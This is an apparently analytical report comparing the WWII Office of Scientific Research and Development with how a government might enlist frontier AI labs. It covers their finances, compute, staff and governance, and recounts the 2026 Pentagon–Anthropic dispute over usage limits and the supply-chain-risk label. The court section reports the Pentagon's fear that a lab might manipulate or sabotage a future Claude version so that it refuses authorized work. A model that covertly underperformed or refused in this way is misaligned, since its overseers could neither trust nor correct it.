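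OpenAI has similar revenue and much larger losses. It took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). By the end of November 2026 its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its target. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and to list its shares in 2027.

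Google DeepMind does not have to raise money from outside investors because its parent company, Alphabet, can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and a $200 million award is about 0.05 percent of that. Google also earns money from its rivals' growth. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, and Google's stake in Anthropic is worth over $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A government would probably gain more influence over Google through antitrust cases than through research funding.

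The OSRD spent $536 million in total, or roughly $10 billion in today's money. That is less than Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter alone, which were $17.5 billion.

The budgets can also be compared as shares of national output, since the US economy was much smaller in the 1940s. In 1942-43 the OSRD spent $142.5 million, or about 0.08 percent of US output. The same share of today's economy would be about $25 billion a year. Anthropic spends about $70 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, or 0.2 percent of output. A modern OSRD would therefore still spend less than Anthropic alone, but it could make substantial offers, especially if it concentrated on a handful of companies.

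### What a tenth of the compute would cost

If the government asked Anthropic for a tenth of its compute, it might pay only what the compute costs, as the OSRD would have done. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company says it makes more than two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Anthropic would therefore lose at least two dollars of sales for every dollar the government paid, leaving it at least a dollar worse off.

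It is unclear which costs that ratio covers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. That is only about $1.35 of revenue per dollar of these two costs combined. How much Anthropic would lose also depends on which computers the government takes. The table shows the possibilities for those six months, assuming that sales fall in proportion to the compute lost and that Anthropic saves nothing else.

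| What the government takes | Cost it repays | Sales lost | Anthropic's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all compute, at $1.35 of sales per dollar | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| A tenth of all compute, at $2 of sales per dollar | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| A tenth of the compute that serves customers | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| A tenth of the compute used for research | $1.0 billion | None at first | None at first |

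Anthropic sold slightly more in the third quarter than in the whole first half, so it would now lose these amounts about every three months. If each dollar of compute brings in two dollars of sales, the loss would be a little over $3 billion a year.

The real loss might be smaller, because a sensible company would give up its least profitable work first and could also look for replacement compute. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that a lab without enough compute has to limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that buying elsewhere is possible but expensive. The company said short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. At a 50 percent premium, for example, replacing $0.8 billion of compute would cost an extra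 $0.4 billion.

The table probably understates the value of research compute, which appears to be the cheapest thing for a lab to give up. Labs use it to train the models they will sell next year, and a lab that fell behind could lose customers to its rivals. A lab would be much more willing to lend research compute if its competitors had to lend some too. The OSRD seldom had to worry about this with universities, since MIT did not risk losing customers to Harvard by working on radar.

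A university that lent a physicist had no sales to lose. If the physicist earned $5,000 a year, the OSRD would pay the university $7,500, including overhead. The university's main difficulty would be finding someone else to teach the classes.

The government could still contract with an AI lab by paying the commercial price. At two dollars of sales per dollar of compute, a tenth of Anthropic's capacity would cost about $7 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, which a government at war can afford. But the government would have to drop the OSRD's rule against profit. It would also have less influence than the OSRD had at MIT, because it would be one of the lab's many large customers.

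### What directors may agree to

Directors of an ordinary American company must act in good faith in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but they do not always have to choose the most profitable option. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, courts generally do not second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves properly and had no personal stake in it. A board could accept a government contract at cost because it expected goodwill, useful experience or later orders. DuPont's wish to avoid being called a war profiteer would probably have been a good enough reason. The decision would be harder to defend if the directors admitted that shareholders would gain nothing from it.

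Anthropic's directors have more freedom than this because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

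This could help or hinder a government. The board could accept a loss on defensive cybersecurity work in a war because the work served the public. It could also turn down a very profitable military contract on the grounds that it was bad for humanity. The legal form does not determine which of these a board should do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the second possibility more than theoretical. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the company's status might lead some investors to value its shares less.

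Those investors could not easily force a policy change. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The chip and cloud companies that put in $26.0 billion received shares that normally carry no votes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust if the employees agree. A government would therefore have to persuade a few people, who might agree or refuse for reasons unrelated to money.

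Shareholders still have some power because they can sell their shares or decline to buy more. A company that expects to raise money again has to take this into account, whatever its charter allows. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, and that they should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Constantin reports that staff are also supposed to plan around six months instead of two years. By these criteria, a research contract without profit would rank low, while a well-paid one that started quickly would rank fairly high. OSRD contracts commonly lasted six months, which would fit this planning period.

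### What the labs have promised to suppliers and customers

Anthropic could still work for the government despite its $895 billion of purchase commitments, which mostly fix what it has to pay. According to Kahn, it owes much of the money to cloud companies however much compute its customers use. If Anthropic set aside a tenth of its capacity for the government, it would still owe the bills for that capacity, so any payment from the government would have to cover them.

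Customers have made far fewer promises in return. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. These contracts give Anthropic a lot of legal freedom to divert compute. But customers who find the service slow or unavailable can move to another lab the same week, and they might not come back after the emergency.

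Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multiyear deals that offer lower prices in exchange for a minimum amount of spending. As of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Such deals make revenue safer, but presumably they also make it harder to divert compute, since a customer who has promised to pay for years will want some assurance that the service will be there. A company that signed many of them might have to break some to fulfill a new contract with the government.

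Some of the compute supply is less secure than the totals suggest. Inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use its data centers, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore end the agreement and sell that capacity to the military, and Anthropic would lose the compute without ever being offered a government contract it could refuse.

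### When a lab runs short of money

We have assumed so far that the labs can get money elsewhere. For OpenAI, that began to look doubtful in the autumn of 2026, when AI stocks fell sharply. The company was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, and its revenue had hardly moved in two months, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

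A company in this position would see a government offer quite differently. An agency spending the OSRD's wartime share of national output would have about $25 billion a year, enough to cover OpenAI's whole funding round. In return, it could ask for reserved compute or fewer restrictions on military use. The company would be legally free to refuse, but it might have no other source of funding, much like a university in 1940 that could not find donors for its research.

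The government's influence may be limited. OpenAI uses up $20 billion in a little over five months at its current rate, so the government would have to keep paying to keep its influence. OpenAI could also cut its spending or rely more on its advertising business, which it told reporters was growing quickly. The government would also gain the most influence over whichever lab was doing worst, which might not be the lab whose models it most wanted.

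Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence that the market fall made investors choosier but left them with plenty of money for a lab they liked. The price range the company set in early November valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks before (Nolan, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, 2026). It then sold the shares above that range, at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

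Anthropic now has more than enough to meet the $70 billion due in its first twelve months. The share sales and the money it had in September total about $264 billion, before fees and any spending since. But that is less than a third of its total commitments, and the rest has to come from future sales or investment. The company says in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them. Its quarterly growth had already slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. If its sales stalled for a year, as OpenAI's did for two months, it could need help quite badly.

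In a war, customers could cut their spending and investors could move to safer assets, while the labs' compute bills stayed the same. A war over Taiwan would be especially hard on the labs, since it could interrupt the supply of advanced chips that their growth plans require. Their independence therefore depends partly on peacetime markets, and a government might find them more willing to take war work in a crisis than you would expect from their 2026 accounts. It is hard to say how likely this is, because wars also increase demand for some things, and AI could easily be one of them.

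Companies that build data centers may run out of money before the AI labs do. The Milwaukee Sun reports worries that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several of them. The government could lend to these builders, much as the Defense Plant Corporation financed factories in the 1940s, and require them to reserve some of their capacity for public use. An AI lab that rented the rest would then depend partly on government money, even if it had never accepted any itself.

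## Who owns the equipment, the models and the staff

The OSRD paid for the place where its biggest laboratory, MIT's Radiation Laboratory, did its research. The government would be doing roughly the same if it financed data centers in return for reserved capacity. But the Radiation Laboratory did not exist before the government decided to fund it, and it closed soon after the war. A frontier AI lab has staff, compute and trained models before the government offers it anything.

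### A laboratory that ran on government money

The Radiation Laboratory started in November 1940 with about 20 scientists according to Gross and Sampat, or 30 physicists according to the American Institute of Physics. By late 1945 it had almost 3,900 people. Many of the researchers came from outside MIT. The director, Lee DuBridge, had been at the University of Rochester, and 69 universities supplied staff, according to the *MIT Radiation Laboratory* entry. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded a few years later, puts the Radiation Laboratory's peak spending at close to $4 million a month, or over $70 million in today's money.

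Because the government was paying, it could decide how to organize the work. The NDRC rejected a suggestion that the laboratory had grown too large and should be split among several universities, because it expected a split to make the research less efficient and harder to keep secret. But it did move the radar-jamming group to Harvard, where the group grew to about 800 people. No official could move a branch of OpenAI to Google in this way.

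The government also owned most of what the laboratory invented, as it did at the OSRD's other big central laboratories. Contracts on these terms made up 86 percent of the OSRD's radar spending. In his 1946 account, *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, DuBridge called the laboratory "a quasi-governmental agency", which seems fair.

The Radiation Laboratory closed on December 31, 1945. Its staff went back to their peacetime work and left behind tons of surplus equipment, according to MIT News. MIT kept a smaller electronics laboratory going. *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*, from MIT News, reports that the armed services gave this smaller laboratory research money and some of the surplus equipment in March 1946. The Radiation Laboratory had no product to sell and no customer other than the government, so it could not have continued after its funding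 ended.

An AI lab could easily survive the end of a government contract. Its main asset is its trained model, a very large file of numbers called weights. The company paid to produce the model and can keep selling access to other customers if the government cancels.

### From the chip maker to the lab

Most labs have more control over their models than over the machines that run them. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips, a manufacturer (usually TSMC in Taiwan) makes them, a cloud company buys them and puts them in a data center, and a lab rents the computing power. Sometimes more companies are involved. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle supplies the computing power, and OpenAI uses it.

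A few cloud and internet companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five labs were using in December 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

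| Lab | Best estimate | Likely range | Main owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

These figures are already old, since OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years and the company planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot easily tell how much of each parent company's hardware goes to its AI lab.

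If the government contracted for a tenth of Anthropic's compute, Anthropic could probably redirect the machines it rents for research, provided its leases allowed this, but it might have no say over some of the others. Cloud companies also sell the labs' models to their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may lack operational control over the machines used for this, and so be unable to switch them to research. Counting these machines differently could change the estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by 10 to 25 percent.

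Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, in June 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026). SpaceX can end the agreement at short notice, so Anthropic could also lose machines it had promised to the government.

The government could instead rent compute directly from the cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, although their share is growing, so the government could rent a lot of capacity without taking any from them. But it would still need a lab to provide the best models and the people who understand them. It would therefore usually need at least two willing companies, whereas the OSRD's arrangement with MIT covered the staff, the site and most of the equipment.

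Google is the main exception to labs renting their compute from other companies, because it designs chips, owns data centers and trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic may come to depend less on the companies they rent from. According to Epoch AI, both are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

### What the government owns

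The US government has powerful computers, mostly at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is now running (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The National Science Foundation paid for Horizon at the University of Texas, which Yarbrough (2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*) calls the country's most powerful academic supercomputer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, plans two more machines at Los Alamos (NNSA 2026).

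Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would be the Department of Energy's largest AI machine. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Solstice and another 10,000 for a smaller system called Equinox. A Blackwell chip can do about as much as two and a half H100s, so Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI was using more than that at the end of 2024, and about seven times as much a year later.

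The largest private sites are also far bigger than Solstice, which would need roughly 180 megawatts, at a little under two kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and Abilene has 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average.

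A government at war could afford to build something as large as the private sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will have cost $58 billion by the time it is complete, about thirty times what the OSRD committed to the Radiation Laboratory, adjusted for inflation. But the government would be buying chips from the same suppliers as the labs, and it would still have to hire staff and train a model, so building a new central laboratory for AI would probably be the slow way to start. It was a quick way in 1940 because no American institution was working on microwave radar on anything like the necessary scale.

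### Buying research and buying access

The OSRD paid for research because the things it wanted did not exist. Nobody could sell the Navy a working proximity fuze in 1940, so the government paid people to try to build one and accepted that some projects would fail. A government that wants a capable AI model today can mostly buy access to one, as other customers do. It pays to send the model questions or tasks, and the lab keeps the weights.

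Buying access to a model is faster and less risky than funding research, but it leaves the buyer more dependent on the seller. An OSRD contractor owed the government a final report, so another contractor could in principle take over the work. A customer who buys access learns little about how to make a model, and the lab can usually change the model or end the service. The government would be safer with a copy of the weights on its own computers, because the copy would keep working after a dispute with the lab. Without the lab's staff to improve it, though, the copy would probably fall behind newer models within months.

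Companies have even given the government free access. In October 2026, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge equals the most that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements could pay any one lab.

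These figures may exaggerate how generous the companies are. A company that values its credits at retail prices gives up less than it announces, and scientists who get used to its tools may become paying customers. The penicillin manufacturers also stood to benefit from giving the OSRD their first supplies free, because they needed the clinical tests.

The government still pays for new research where it wants something the market does not provide. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. One call for proposals offered $293 million and required the larger teams to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 awards. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year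 In*, reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds from other science to the mission.

In a war, the government might want a model that could run on a damaged ship with no connection to a data center, or one trained on secret sonar recordings. Few commercial customers would pay for either, so a lab would have little reason to develop them on its own. An OSRD-style contract would suit this work quite well. Besides money, the government could offer access to the sonar recordings, which it owns.

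### Six questions about the problem

Gross and Sampat use six questions to compare large research problems. The table gives their answers for three cases. The answers in the added column, on mobilizing AI in a war, are judgments and do not come from their paper.

| Question | OSRD | Manhattan Project and Apollo | Climate change | AI in a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a single technical goal? | No | Yes | No | No |
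| Are the users concentrated or diffuse? | Diffuse, within the military | Concentrated | Diffuse | Diffuse |
| Is coordination with other agencies and countries valuable? | Yes | Not much | Yes | Yes |
| Must users change their practices? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do private companies have a large role in deployment? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| How much existing capital needs upgrading or replacing? | Little | Little | A lot | A lot |

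AI resembles the OSRD's problem on the first four questions and climate change on all six. The answer to the first question depends on what the government is trying to do. An army might want AI for translation, logistics, cyberdefense and dozens of other jobs, much as the OSRD ran dozens of programs. Someone who thinks all that matters is reaching AGI first would answer "yes" and have a better case for copying the Manhattan Project.

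The users would be at least as diffuse as the OSRD's, since power companies and hospitals would also need AI to defend against cyberattacks. Coordination would be valuable but difficult. In 1940 a British mission got the radar program going by bringing the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device for generating powerful microwaves. The OSRD's medical committee circulated progress reports among its researchers. AI labs are commercial rivals and would be reluctant to share their methods like this.

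Radar also required new tactics and trained operators. Military testers often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests, so the OSRD eventually sent scientists into the field. Soldiers would probably need similar help to learn when they could rely on an AI system. Such field support, which depends more on people than on compute, may be the part of the OSRD's work most worth copying.

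The comparison is weakest on the last two questions. The military operated its own radar sets once it had bought them, but a company may keep running an AI model even when soldiers use it. Existing capital hinders action on climate change, because old power stations stand in the way of cleaner ones, but it would help the government with AI. The government would need data centers, and using existing ones would save it years of building, though their owners would have to agree.

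### Whether the staff would stay

Scientists were scarcer than money at the OSRD, and it ranked its projects partly to decide which should get the best people. It moved scientists mostly by asking them and their employers.

An AI lab can reassign its researchers to a government project because they are ordinary employees, but keeping them is harder. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and had plenty of compute. Altman returned within days. An unhappy physicist at the Radiation Laboratory had no comparable offer and might have been drafted after leaving.

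Some employees object to military work itself. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after thousands of its staff protested. Many of the protesters might feel differently in a war for national survival, as scientists did in the 1940s. But AI labs also employ many foreign citizens, who would have difficulty getting security clearances even if they were willing to do the work.

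Money is probably the main thing keeping people at a lab. Companies usually hand over employees' shares gradually, so anyone who leaves early gives some up, though this matters less to people who are already rich. Anthropic said in its November filing that, just before going public, it would create a class of stock for employees with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Staff who disliked a war contract might therefore have some formal influence as well as the option of leaving.

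The government would have few good ways to stop researchers from leaving. Congress could bring back conscription, but that could not force drafted researchers to come up with good ideas. During the Second World War the government restricted job changes by workers in essential industries, and a modern government might try the same with AI researchers. In January 1944 Roosevelt also asked Congress for a national service law that would have let the government assign civilians to jobs, but Congress never passed one, even though the war was popular.

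Researchers may become less important if AI takes over more of their work. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems develop better AI systems. If that succeeds, a lab could keep operating after losing many of its staff, and a government that had the models and the machines would have much less need to persuade the researchers.

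## What happened when the Pentagon contracted with AI labs

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and within eight months of the agreements the government was trying to remove the company from federal business. The dispute was over usage restrictions, the contract terms by which an AI company forbids certain uses of its model.

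### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025 and the other three in July. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and was meant to integrate AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The office was therefore mostly paying the labs to adapt models they already had, which is quite different from the open-ended research the OSRD paid for.

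Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, partly through other contractors such as the software company Palantir. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 it offered Claude to all three branches of government for one dollar, the same fee DuPont charged for its work at Hanford, though Anthropic presumably hoped for paying customers later.

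Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon granted the clearance and made the 2025 award, and there is no record that it considered them a security risk at the time.

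### The argument over "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

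Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

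Anthropic's argument about weapons is one any manufacturer might make about a product that is not ready. Its argument about surveillance is harder to present as an engineering concern, because it rests partly on a view that the law is inadequate. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would go against its founders' purpose in starting the company, so better test results might not have settled the matter.

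According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in either use Anthropic had forbidden: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had plenty of other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

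As an example, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering exceptions to two narrow rules, and there is no evidence that it asked to approve operations in general, though nobody would want to call a supplier during a missile attack.

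Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. An army would be difficult to run if each supplier had its own rules. However, the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, so "any lawful use" gives a worried supplier very little protection.

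### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. It is doubtful that the law reaches that far, and the government has not tested it on an AI lab.

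These threats are somewhat inconsistent, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems. A defense official said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

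Hegseth's post went further than ending a contract by barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic rents much of its compute from cloud companies. Taken literally, the order could have shut Anthropic down, however much its other customers were willing to pay.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received in letters on March 4, was narrower. It barred the company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, either directly or through other contractors. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had previously used the designation only for companies it suspected of ties to hostile governments, and Anthropic is the only American company to have received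 it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The government's first formal step was to exclude Anthropic, but Hegseth announced that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", including criminal consequences, if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. The threat seems unnecessary, because Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

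Negotiations continued regardless. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never signed it.

### What the other labs agreed to

xAI signed a contract for classified work before Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans.

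These terms sound much like the ones the Pentagon had just rejected, but OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. In a memo to staff that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but limits that depend on government policy are weaker because the government can change that policy.

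Google was still negotiating in February. In April it reportedly signed a contract that let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly discouraged mass surveillance and weapons that operate without human supervision, but it gave Google no veto.

Most of the suppliers signed, and the Pentagon kept its clause. The NDRC had to concede on patents in 1940, when it had few other sources of industrial research. The Pentagon had at least three other labs, and each could expect to gain any business Anthropic lost. A lab probably has little power to change the government's terms unless its competitors also object.

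How freely the later signers agreed is less clear. xAI had accepted before the threats became public, and OpenAI may well have wanted the work anyway. But from February 27 every lab knew that it could lose far more than the contract by refusing. Some OpenAI and Google employees disliked this enough to file a brief supporting Anthropic in court, though only in a personal capacity.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than Hegseth had allowed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the department was about to finish moving its classified work, more than six months after the order. The government cannot switch labs as quickly as a business customer can, because each model needs security testing and approval. This makes it more dependent on its existing suppliers than its size would suggest.

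### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It filed one in federal district court in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations on March 26. Her final ruling, on August 27, went mostly in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by defense contractors.

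Much of the case concerned what Anthropic could do to a model the military was already using. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, once the Pentagon had a copy of the model running on its systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. A new version had to pass the Pentagon's own tests before it could replace the old one.

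The government then argued instead that the real danger was that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. This is more plausible, because labs do train their models to refuse some requests and tests can miss things, but it applies to every lab. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

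The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On April 8 it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on, partly because the country was at war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply.

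At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a department that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought that weighing such risks was Hegseth's job.

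For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Because of Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can still buy Claude. The government's appeal against her first injunction was still pending in October.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by then.

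CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill under discussion in Congress in July would have stopped the Pentagon from applying the supply-chain risk label to an American company for declining contract terms.

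The government has not been consistent about Anthropic. In April, after the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency started using Mythos around the same time, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the exclusion after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

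Anthropic's sales grew enormously during the dispute, which shows that a lab can refuse the Pentagon and prosper. But its independence depended on a court as well as on its revenue. Judge Lin blocked the boycott less than four weeks after it took effect, and by then over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, so its growth does not show that a lab could survive everything the government tried to do.

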